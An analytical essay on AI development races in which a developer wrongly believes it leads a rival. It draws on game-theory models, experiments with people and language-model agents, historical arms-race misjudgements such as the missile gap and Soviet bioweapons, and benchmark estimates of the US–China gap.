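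In the first pattern, Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so they may both pause or both race. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, and in Safe Harmony both pause. Preemption is most common when the states are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues suggest that greater uncertainty about the gap would make a stable moratorium more likely, but they leave this to future work. Their suggestion also concerns states that know they are uncertain.

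The paper's formulas also show when a false lead would change a state's decision. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation with this model, that the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and technological uncertainty is 0.1. On the earlier scale, where full precautions take 30 months, racing saves 4.5 months. If a disaster is as bad as victory is good, a state pauses against a racing rival only if it believes it is at least 6.5 months ahead. The table shows what happens when a state wrongly believes it is 12 months ahead of a rival that is actually level with it and knows what it believes.

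| Cost of disaster (value of victory = 1) | Real 12-month lead | False 12-month lead | Known tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader pauses, laggard races: 1% risk | Victim pauses, thief races: 12% | Both race: 15% |
| 3 | Leader pauses, laggard races: 1% | Both pause: 0% | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% |
| 10 | Both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% |

The risks in the first row are those worked out earlier. The victim's expected payoff in that row is 0.06, but it would have been 0.28 if both sides had known they were level and had raced, so the victim would be better off with the truth. In the static model, the victim of a complete theft was better off with its false lead than with a known tie, because the thief was careful and a known tie meant certain disaster. Here the thief takes a fixed 15% risk either way.

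The second row is more surprising. A laggard that really is 12 months behind races, because it would almost never win by pausing. But a thief that has caught up has an even chance of winning if both sides pause, and at this cost of disaster it prefers that to racing. The false lead also helps the two sides coordinate, because the thief knows that its victim will pause. In a known tie, each side might race for fear that the other will. The thief pauses only if it also fears disaster enough. If it puts the cost of disaster at 1 while the victim puts it at 3, it races and the risk is again 12%.

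### What a warning gives away

Developers learn about their rivals partly from what those rivals choose to announce. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a warning helps defenders prepare but may also prompt a rival to speed up. In the paper's numerical example, a rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings, and advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings, compared with 28% for other laboratories.

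Rewarding laboratories for publishing can raise the risk of an accident. In the example, warnings made without any outside reward lower this risk by 0.020 percentage points compared with no warnings. A small reward increases the reduction to 0.039 points, but the larger reward used for the figures above reduces it to 0.024 points, because the rival speeds up more often. With a still larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the risk is 0.08 points higher than with no warnings. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model, because a laboratory that would itself suffer from an accident stays silent if it expects the rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning does good.

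A confidential channel to defenders works better, even though confidential reports in the example protect people less well than public ones. When laboratories can choose to report publicly or confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk grows from 0.024 to 0.16 points.

Ding gives an example of how quickly developers can react to signs of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A false rumour could have had the same effect, so a developer may also wrongly believe that it is behind.

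A thief would react differently to a warning because it already has the model, so it would learn only about the danger, not about the victim's progress. Learning of the danger might make it more careful, but in Ding's example, a rival that is certain the laboratory is advanced still gains by speeding up after the danger is confirmed.

### Transparency and secrecy

Secrecy about capabilities often makes the race safer in the static models, but the case for it is weaker when developers can respond to each other. A firm can slow down without falling behind if its rival will see this and do the same, but long lags or hidden progress prevent this. To respond this way, the rival needs to know whether the firm is still advancing, but not how it built its models or what dangers it has found in them.

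More openness than that has both benefits and risks. Stafford and colleagues expect it to help when it brings two hostile states level, because neither is then desperate to catch up. But it may also give a weak laggard just enough knowledge to make a gamble worthwhile, and a leader that expects its secrets to leak has a reason to use its advantage quickly. Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, states avoid their most powerful technology as long as each attempt carries more than a 20% risk of disaster. Once research has brought the risk below about 17%, they use that technology at every stage of the race.

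According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reliable verification makes the early part of a race safer, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can concentrate on safety. Near the end, verification may show a laggard that its rival is about to win. The laggard may then deploy an unsafe system at once, especially if it believes its own safety work is better than the rival's. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

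On balance, these models support letting rivals check whether the others have slowed down, while keeping technical details and most warnings about specific dangers confidential. This support is only theoretical, and the table on trust shows that better monitoring can make things worse. But this happened only in a narrow range of trust, and firms with no way to see whether their rivals had slowed down had little reason to slow down themselves.

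Verification could also make the leader overestimate its lead. Inspectors who counted a rival's chips and training runs might correctly report that it had done too little training to catch up, but fail to notice that it had copied the leader's weights. The leader would then be more confident than before the inspection, and might slow down just as its rival drew level. To support a pause, inspectors would also have to check the leader's own systems for signs of copying and test what the rival's models can do.

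## Experiments with people, AI agents and war games

In the static models, a developer that wrongly believes it is ahead does limited harm because both it and the rival that has secretly caught up take precautions, but real people might not. Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which players can trade safety for speed and one wrongly believes it is ahead, though several experiments have tested parts of this scenario.

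### Two people in a race

The closest experiment is by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which pairs of online participants played companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Each round also paid up to 2.4 points, always more for Unsafe than for Safe.

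At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser kept a few points whatever happened to the winner, so enmity, as the race models define it, was close to its maximum of 1.

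Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. At a maximum risk of 10%, they chose it significantly more often, 64% of the time, but the researchers added that version only after seeing the first results.

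They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The table shows how three facts about the race related to the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, with p-values in brackets. A positive number means more Unsafe play.

| | Exploratory model | Same, allowing for first-round choice | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.64 (0.001) | 0.61 (0.002) | 0.28 (0.057) |
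| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.24 (0.113) | −0.30 (0.048) | −0.29 (0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the last round | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.62 (below 0.001) |

A coefficient of 0.61 means that a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival plays Safe would have about a 65% chance after the rival plays Unsafe. Being a step ahead would lower a 50% chance to about 43%, and being a step behind would raise it to 57%. The effect of position is significant at the 5% level in only one of the three models. In the preregistered model, the effect of the rival's move also narrowly misses that level.

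The estimate for position also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position, regardless of the previous moves, also link being ahead to more Unsafe play, but the effect is not significant. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many who prefer to play Unsafe. The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. There is better evidence that players respond to a rival's moves, although it too comes from an exploratory analysis.

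The players saw their true positions on the screen, so the experiment supports only an inference about players who are wrong about their positions. People chose Safe more often after their rival had done so, which gives some indirect support to the idea that a thief would be careful when its victim is careful. But these players had not stolen anything, and they knew that their rivals could see what they were doing.

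### AI agents in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Each model played 30 races, ten at each level of risk. Five of the seven come from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines. The table compares the models with the people in the original experiment. A statistical model predicted each Unsafe choice from five facts about the race, and the last two columns show how much two of those facts contributed.

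| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

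GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with its rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. Both copies of Claude reacted to the risk in the same way and so appeared to be reacting to each other, which makes the 43% in the third column misleading. Claude's sharp switch is closer than people's behaviour to an evolutionary model of the game, which predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk.

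People also differed more from one another than copies of Claude Opus 5 did. Pham and colleagues sorted similar sequences of play into eleven groups. People appeared in all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. An average over many copies of one model therefore poorly represents a population of developers.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arose because frequent Unsafe play put agents in the lead, the same problem as in the human data. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless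 of its position. Measuring the effect of position itself would require an experiment that assigns positions at random.

AI agents can also form false beliefs by accident. The researchers tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main group of seven, understood the game. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and updated it after a move only 22% of the time. Such an agent may be wrong about who is ahead even when its prompt contains all the information needed to tell. The researchers did not test whether these mistakes changed its choices.

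The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Changing the executive it described from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, by contrast, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, but they show that an experimenter's wording could easily outweigh the effect of a false lead.

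### What people do when they hear where they stand

Researchers have manipulated beliefs about position more directly in contests that involve effort but not safety. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) asked people to press two keys in turn as fast as possible for two 30-second periods. In an early version of the experiment, 111 people competed for $3 against the score of an earlier participant. During the break, some learned that they were one point behind, some that they were one point ahead, and the rest heard nothing about the score. The researchers chose each opponent so that the feedback was true.

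Participants tended to speed up after the break, especially those who were one point behind. The published test statistics imply that this group improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than people who heard nothing. The effect is sizeable, but it is based on only about 24 people who were behind. Those one point ahead improved about as much as those who heard nothing.

*How losing can increase your chances of winning* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that the published version used false feedback. The researchers told participants that they were far behind, just behind, tied or just ahead, or told them nothing. According to Scientific American, the researchers assigned these conditions at random, and effort rose only among people who believed they were just behind. A false belief about position can therefore change behaviour by itself, although a small false lead did not make people slow down.

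That asymmetry is only weak evidence against the static models' account of theft, which requires the misled leader to slow down. A player one point ahead in a key-pressing game has almost no lead to give up, and no reason to give it up, since slowing down made nobody safer. Berger and Pope also reported that professional basketball teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead, but this finding is disputed. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* found no such effect in three other sports, or in basketball outside the original period, whereas *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning* found it in other eras and leagues.

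People do ease off when effort is costly and their lead is large. *Deception and Incentives*, by Ederer and Fehr, reports an experiment with 192 science students in Zurich, in which pairs competed over two stages for a prize. In each stage, each contestant chose an effort level from 1 to 100, with higher levels costing more, and the computer added a random number. The contestant with the higher total won. Between the stages, contestants received no feedback, a true report of the gap between their scores, or a report from a third player, the principal, who earned more when they worked harder and was free to lie about the gap.

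After true reports, contestants worked less the wider the gap was. A gap 20 points wider reduced second-stage effort by about 6 to 11 points. Both leaders and laggards eased off, but leaders did so less. This supports the assumption that a leader will use a lead if it gains something by doing so. Leaders in the experiment saved effort, whereas a leading AI developer would gain time for precautions.

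Most principals understated the gap to make the contest look close, and real gaps were on average about twice as large as reported ones. Contestants still paid attention to the reports but allowed for some lying, and those who had seen suspiciously small gaps more often put in less effort. By the last three of 15 rounds, first-stage effort was almost 25% lower than with true feedback or no feedback.

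Possibly false information was thus worse for the principals than no information. It was less bad for the contestants, because the prizes were fixed and both saved effort. In an AI race, where extra effort means fewer precautions, a similar drop in effort would make the outcome safer. The comparison with theft is limited, however, because the owner of stolen weights gets no warning and no practice rounds. The contestants knew that the principal might lie, so they were uncertain and became suspicious over the 15 rounds.

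More information about a rival does not always change how hard people compete overall. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) ran a two-stage auction in which both players pay their bids but only the higher total wins. They compared four kinds of truthful feedback after the first stage, from the exact bid to only a ranking, and found no detectable effect on total bids. Players bid less in the second stage when the gap between their first-stage bids was large, but the drop was smaller than the theory predicts.

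Two other experiments measured something closer to cutting corners. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) found that people competing for a reward gathered less evidence the further they were behind the best score in their group, although the results were noisy. A developer that skips tests because it believes it is behind would be acting similarly. Villeval and co-authors studied cheating in a contest where players reported their own results. Competition made people lie more only if their opponent could lie too. Continuously seeing the opponent's reported results did not increase lying in the contest. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, what a rival was willing or able to do seems to have mattered more than the score.

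### The missing experiment

A direct test could use the same choice between Safe and Unsafe but fix the race at ten rounds and have each player decide once, in secret, how many rounds to play Safe. A player who chose Safe in all ten rounds would advance 5 fewer steps than one who always chose Unsafe, so a two-step head start would equal a lead of 0.4, the 12-month lead in the earlier examples. The maximum risk would be 100%, so a winner who never chose Safe would certainly fail. One player, the owner, would start level with its rival or two steps ahead, and the experimenter would vary what each player believed.

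| Condition | True lead | What the owner believes | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 0 | They are level | They are level, and the owner knows |
| No information | 0 | Only the odds of each possible gap | Only the odds of each possible gap |
| False lead | 0 | It is two steps ahead | They are level, and the owner does not know |
| False lead, rival misjudges the owner | 0 | It is two steps ahead | They are level, and the owner knows |
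| Real lead | 2 steps | It is two steps ahead | The owner is two steps ahead |

The players start level in the first four conditions, so any difference in their choices would come from their beliefs. Random assignment would also avoid the problem that players who habitually choose Unsafe end up in front. The static models predict about four Safe rounds from an owner that believes it is ahead, nearly as many from a rival that has secretly caught up and knows the owner is mistaken, and hardly any from two players who know they are level.

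Either prediction about the false lead could fail. If misled owners hurried as much as owners who knew they were tied, the false lead would be no safer than a known tie. If the owners slowed down but their rivals still chose Unsafe in every round, the owners' caution would only help a reckless rival win. No existing experiment tests how a rival behaves when it knows its opponent is mistaken.

Creating the false belief is awkward because many economists refuse to lie to participants. They refuse partly because people who suspect a lie behave differently, as Ederer and Fehr's contestants did. The experimenter could instead tell owners that rivals can sometimes copy their progress in secret, without saying how often. Each owner would then see true records of a few earlier races, but a randomly chosen half of the owners would see only races without copying. The experimenter could pay owners for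 accurate estimates of the chance that their lead was gone. Owners who had seen no copying would probably put that chance far too low, even though nobody had lied to them. Owners could also be allowed to pay to check their rival's position, which would show whether the most confident owners are the least likely to look.

The experiment would need about 900 people, with 90 pairs in each of the five conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share of Unsafe choices between owners in two conditions. This assumes that the share varies across players about as much as in Fernández Domingos and Han's data, where its standard deviation was about 24 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many people.

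AI agents could provide an easy trial run, because an experimenter can create a false lead by changing one line of a prompt and can repeat the race thousands of times. The experimenter would first have to check that the agents can tell who is ahead, and would also have to repeat the test with different wordings to make sure that the false lead caused the result.

War games could show how experienced officials act when they wrongly believe they are ahead. Officials who can argue, investigate and ask for more intelligence may act quite differently from a stranger in an experiment who chooses between two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, and RAND's Day After exercises put participants in the place of senior officials facing a crisis. A facilitator could give one team an outdated estimate of its rival's capability and record whether anyone questioned it,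 what evidence first raised doubts and what the team did next. Each game would yield only one such record, which is too few to measure a difference in risk.

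## Historical races run on false estimates

Historians can now compare what some officials in real races believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing. The table gives four cases. In three of them, a government feared a rival programme that was far smaller than the government thought or no longer existed. In the fourth, the Sputnik case, a government underestimated its rival, as the victim of an undetected theft would.

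| Case | What one side believed | What was true | What that side did | When it learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Germany might build an atomic bomb first | Germany had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 | The US built the bomb at top speed | Late 1944 |
| Sputnik | The Soviet satellite was further off than it was | The Soviet Union was about to launch | The US gave its own satellite low priority, then hurried | October 1957 |
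| Missile gap | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles | It had about four in 1961 | The US rushed to build missiles | 1961 |
| Biological weapons | The US still had a secret programme | The US had ended its programme in 1969 | The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own | Never officially |

### The German bomb

The physicists who urged the US to build an atomic bomb, among them Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, feared that Hitler would get one first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and there seemed no reason to think Germany would lose its lead. But Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races. German experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the project's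 leading physicist, also could not rule out that the reaction would ignite the atmosphere. Germany had been out of the race for half a year when scientists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction that December.

At first, the fear of a German bomb reflected uncertainty more than error. Someone who gave Germany a one-in-five chance of a bomb in 1939 was not wrong, and even that chance might have justified an American programme. The fear became a false belief only after mid-1942, and that belief lasted more than two years. In a set of reviews in the Texas National Security Review, McDonnell points out that the Americans could confidently rule out a German bomb only after they gained access to the German scientists.

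The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, assuming the US would be unlikely to have spent so much in peacetime.

The effect on precautions is harder to establish. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately asked for a delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests. The team found this very unlikely, but some of its members went on worrying. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany. That cannot explain the last step, because the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. Only Japan was still fighting, and it had no serious nuclear programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project when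 it became clear that Germany had given up, but few others did. (Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe Einstein's regret about the bomb as something he wrote to President Roosevelt. Their source is a Newsweek article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death.)

*The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* attributes much of the wartime American biological weapons programme to a perceived German threat, although Japan was far more active. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, lists Germany among the countries with no offensive programme. By 1943, the main American research centre employed about 3,900 people. Soviet leaders learned of the Allied programmes soon after the war, and Zilinskas thinks they may have expanded their own to match. If so, the mistaken fear of Germany helped create an American programme that the Soviets then had reason to fear.

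### From Sputnik to the missile gap

Before October 1957 the US made the opposite mistake. It knew that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite project, Vanguard, until Sputnik was launched on 4 October. Vanguard's attempt in December failed, and an Army team launched the first American satellite at the end of January. By the end of the following summer, the US had also founded NASA and a new agency for military research.

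This is the closest of the four cases to a false lead, but it only partly fits. Vanguard was delayed, but nobody had slowed it down to make it safer. Eisenhower may also have been less mistaken than he seemed. American Heritage argues that the US was ahead in both missiles and space, and that he knew more about this than the public did. That is a generous view of 1957, when the Soviet Union had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and the US had not. American officials had made a similar mistake about the atomic bomb. They expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build one, but it took only four years after the war, with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project.

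The shock of Sputnik helped turn an underestimate into a much larger overestimate. Five weeks after the launch, the Gaither Report, a secret study for Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets worked, but not how many the Soviet Union was making. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, the Soviet Union decided in 1958 against a large build-up.

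According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the Army and Navy dissented from the high estimates, but to little effect. The Army, Navy and Air Force were competing for money, so all three had a financial stake in the estimates. American intelligence had made much the same error about bombers a few years earlier. It credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the US built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model that had caused the alarm.

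In 1961, the US learned that it was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled a new estimate of exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which would still have put the US ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues count over 1,000 US ICBMs by 1965, so nearly all of the build-up came after the government knew the gap was false. The scare may have created plans and production lines that nobody wanted to stop, or the US may have wanted the missiles anyway. This uncertainty makes it hard to judge the estimate in *Are you really in a race?* that the scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years. According to the Bulletin article, a president now has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. This seriously reduces safety, but the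 danger comes from having such missiles rather than from building them carelessly.

Correcting the error in public carried a risk too. In October 1961, a US official gave a speech that let the Soviet Union know its bluff had failed. The same essay suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, though nobody can test this claim.

### A programme that one side had closed

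In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The US then destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In April 1972, it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and other countries that banned such weapons. But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

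Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the US was cheating as well. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB said that the American work continued. In August 1972, a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The treaty provided no way to check, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site inspections that Britain had proposed. Believers could also explain the closures by assuming that the work had moved to universities and companies. Zilinskas reports that this was still the Russian position in 2016.

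Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have had evidence that the American programme was over, but did not necessarily pass it on. Others had their own reasons to want the Soviet programme expanded. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov needed money for molecular biology, and reportedly said that the Communist Party would not fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. The Soviet programme also dated from 1928, when the US had none. So the false belief that the American programme continued probably made the expansion easier to justify, but it was hardly the only cause.

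US agencies may have strengthened that belief. From 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They continued after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to report that a secret offensive programme still existed. The National Security Council and the CIA discovered this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) described the role of Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working for US intelligence, and asked whether the deception had been too clever.

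The deception's effect is disputed. According to the Bangor Daily News (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that the false belief "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the same book, states more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

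These views are compatible, because the lies could have increased anthrax production without causing the violation. The messages ran from late 1969 to mid-1971, while Soviet leaders were deciding on the expansion, so they could have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove that they did. Leitenberg notes that the available Communist Party documents never mention the deception. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is only weak evidence against an influence.

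In December 1991, Soviet experts toured Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American biological weapons programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) reports that one of them, Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, defected within a year. The US and Britain said that the Soviet programme was still running in September 1992, so the chance to see that the American one had ended had not been enough to stop it.

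### The Sverdlovsk release

An accident in the Soviet programme is the closest thing in these cases to the disasters in race models. In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that people fell ill up to 4 km away and animals up to 50 km away, and that at least 66 people died. The true death toll is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the accident to illustrate the dangers of a race but wrongly date it to 1982.

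If a false fear of American anthrax led the Soviet Union to make more of its own, it also made such an accident more likely. But the link between that fear and the accident is uncertain. Military scientists had worked at the site since 1949, long before Nixon's announcement. Sahl and colleagues found no sign of genetic engineering in the strain, so the anthrax does not seem to have come from the new genetic research that the expansion was meant to support. Accounts of the accident point to a mistake during routine maintenance, and nothing suggests that the staff were hurrying to keep up with the US.

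### Do the cases fit the private-information model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the missile gap as a race with private information. They argue that Soviet leaders hoped the US would give up if it thought it was far behind. Without proof of Soviet strength, they say, the US thought its own capability was relatively low and raced instead.

This reading fits poorly because private information means knowing the true odds about a rival's capability, while the American estimates gave near certainty to a false claim. In that model without luck, each state also sets its precautions by its own capability, so a scare about Soviet missiles should have changed nothing. The public-information rule fits the American reaction better if the state applies it to a false belief about who is ahead. Under that rule, at maximum enmity, a state that is sure it is behind takes no precautions, however large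 it thinks the gap is.

The missile gap is an odd example for Emery-Xu and colleagues' theory. They distinguish races for a new technology from races to accumulate existing weapons, and their model covers only the first kind. Both countries had successfully tested ICBMs by the end of 1958, and the scare was about how many missiles each side had. The published version of the paper rightly omits a claim, made in an August 2023 draft, that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead.

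Their other private-information case is South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons programme from 1971 until it dismantled the weapons in 1990 and 1991. They argue that this secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were. The US was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but did not know the size of the programme. This suspicion is closer to uncertainty than to confident error, so the private-information label fits better here.

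Still, the case is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, because it is unclear who would have raced. The superpowers were decades ahead of South Africa, though Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as close to a capable leader, and their paper names no neighbour that could have built a bomb. They also describe South Africa's first weapon, from 1979, as thermonuclear. The country built only simpler fission bombs, so its gap with the superpowers was wider than they imply.

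Sputnik supports their theory better. When the public launch showed the US that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the US sped up, as the model predicts for close rivals. But the US had been slow before the launch because it underestimated the Soviet Union, and their model leaves out such errors.

### What history can and cannot show

The false fears were mainly mistakes about whether a rival was racing at all. They resemble the slow detection and distrust in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Americans took over two years to learn that Germany had given up on a bomb, and about three to learn that the Soviet Union had decided against a missile build-up. Soviet officials did not accept that the American biological weapons programme had ended for more than 20 years, even though Nixon had announced it publicly. A developer that pauses may therefore need to give its rivals much better evidence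 than a public statement.

The cases show that such errors happen, can last for years and can change how hard governments work, but not how much risk each error added, because nobody can observe the same race with correct beliefs. Counting disasters doesn't help much either. Suppose that a race based on a false belief has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a well-informed race has a 5% chance. Four races of the first kind would all end without a catastrophe 66% of the time, and four of the second kind 81% of the time, so four races without a catastrophe are weak evidence about which kind is safer. The historical sample is also biased, because a race that ended badly enough might leave no historians to study it.

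The known cases are a biased sample too, because historians can study only the errors that somebody exposed. Some came to light because the Allies captured German scientists, and others because Soviet weapons scientists defected or later gave interviews. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since 1975, but describes other accidents as nearly certain to have happened. Undetected thefts are especially likely to be missing from the sample.

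People also remember some errors better than others. According to Wohlstetter (1974), the US underestimated future Soviet missile forces after the brief missile gap scare, even as people came to believe that it regularly overestimated them. Wohlstetter had worked at RAND during the scare and was hardly neutral. But his point applies to any collection of cautionary tales, so three famous cases of false fear and one of false confidence do not show that false fear is more common.

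## What AI developers know about their rivals today

AI developers can assess their rivals more easily than American officials could in the 1950s, when they had to estimate Soviet missile production without seeing the factories. Developers can test a rival's model as soon as it comes out, and they can download many Chinese models, but they can test only what the rival chooses to release.

### Estimates from released models

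Researchers estimate a gap in months by giving models from both sides the same tests, called benchmarks, combining the scores into one scale, and calculating how long ago the leaders reached the laggards' current level. The research group Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

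The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by that spring. It estimated each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's estimates imply that the newer GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time.

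On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 seemed only about two months behind. But DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The choice of tests matters so much because the best models all score close to the maximum on the easier ones. V4 and GPT-5.5 tied at 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. This may also be why Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of just 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, only weeks before CAISI published its estimate of eight months. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models, which anyone can download, lag almost twice as far behind on private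 benchmarks as on public ones.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Chinese and US models since 2023, on a combined index | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 and the best US models | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 and US models, on CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 and US models, on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | About 2 months |
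| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models since January, on a combined index | 4 months on average |

The last row compares open models with closed ones, whatever their country. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out some eight months apart. The same difference in capability can therefore equal four months or eight, depending on how fast the leading models were improving at the time. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 adds in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps and a new model rarely matches an older rival's score exactly. An analyst must therefore compare the trailing model with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line fitted to them all, and each choice gives a different number of months.

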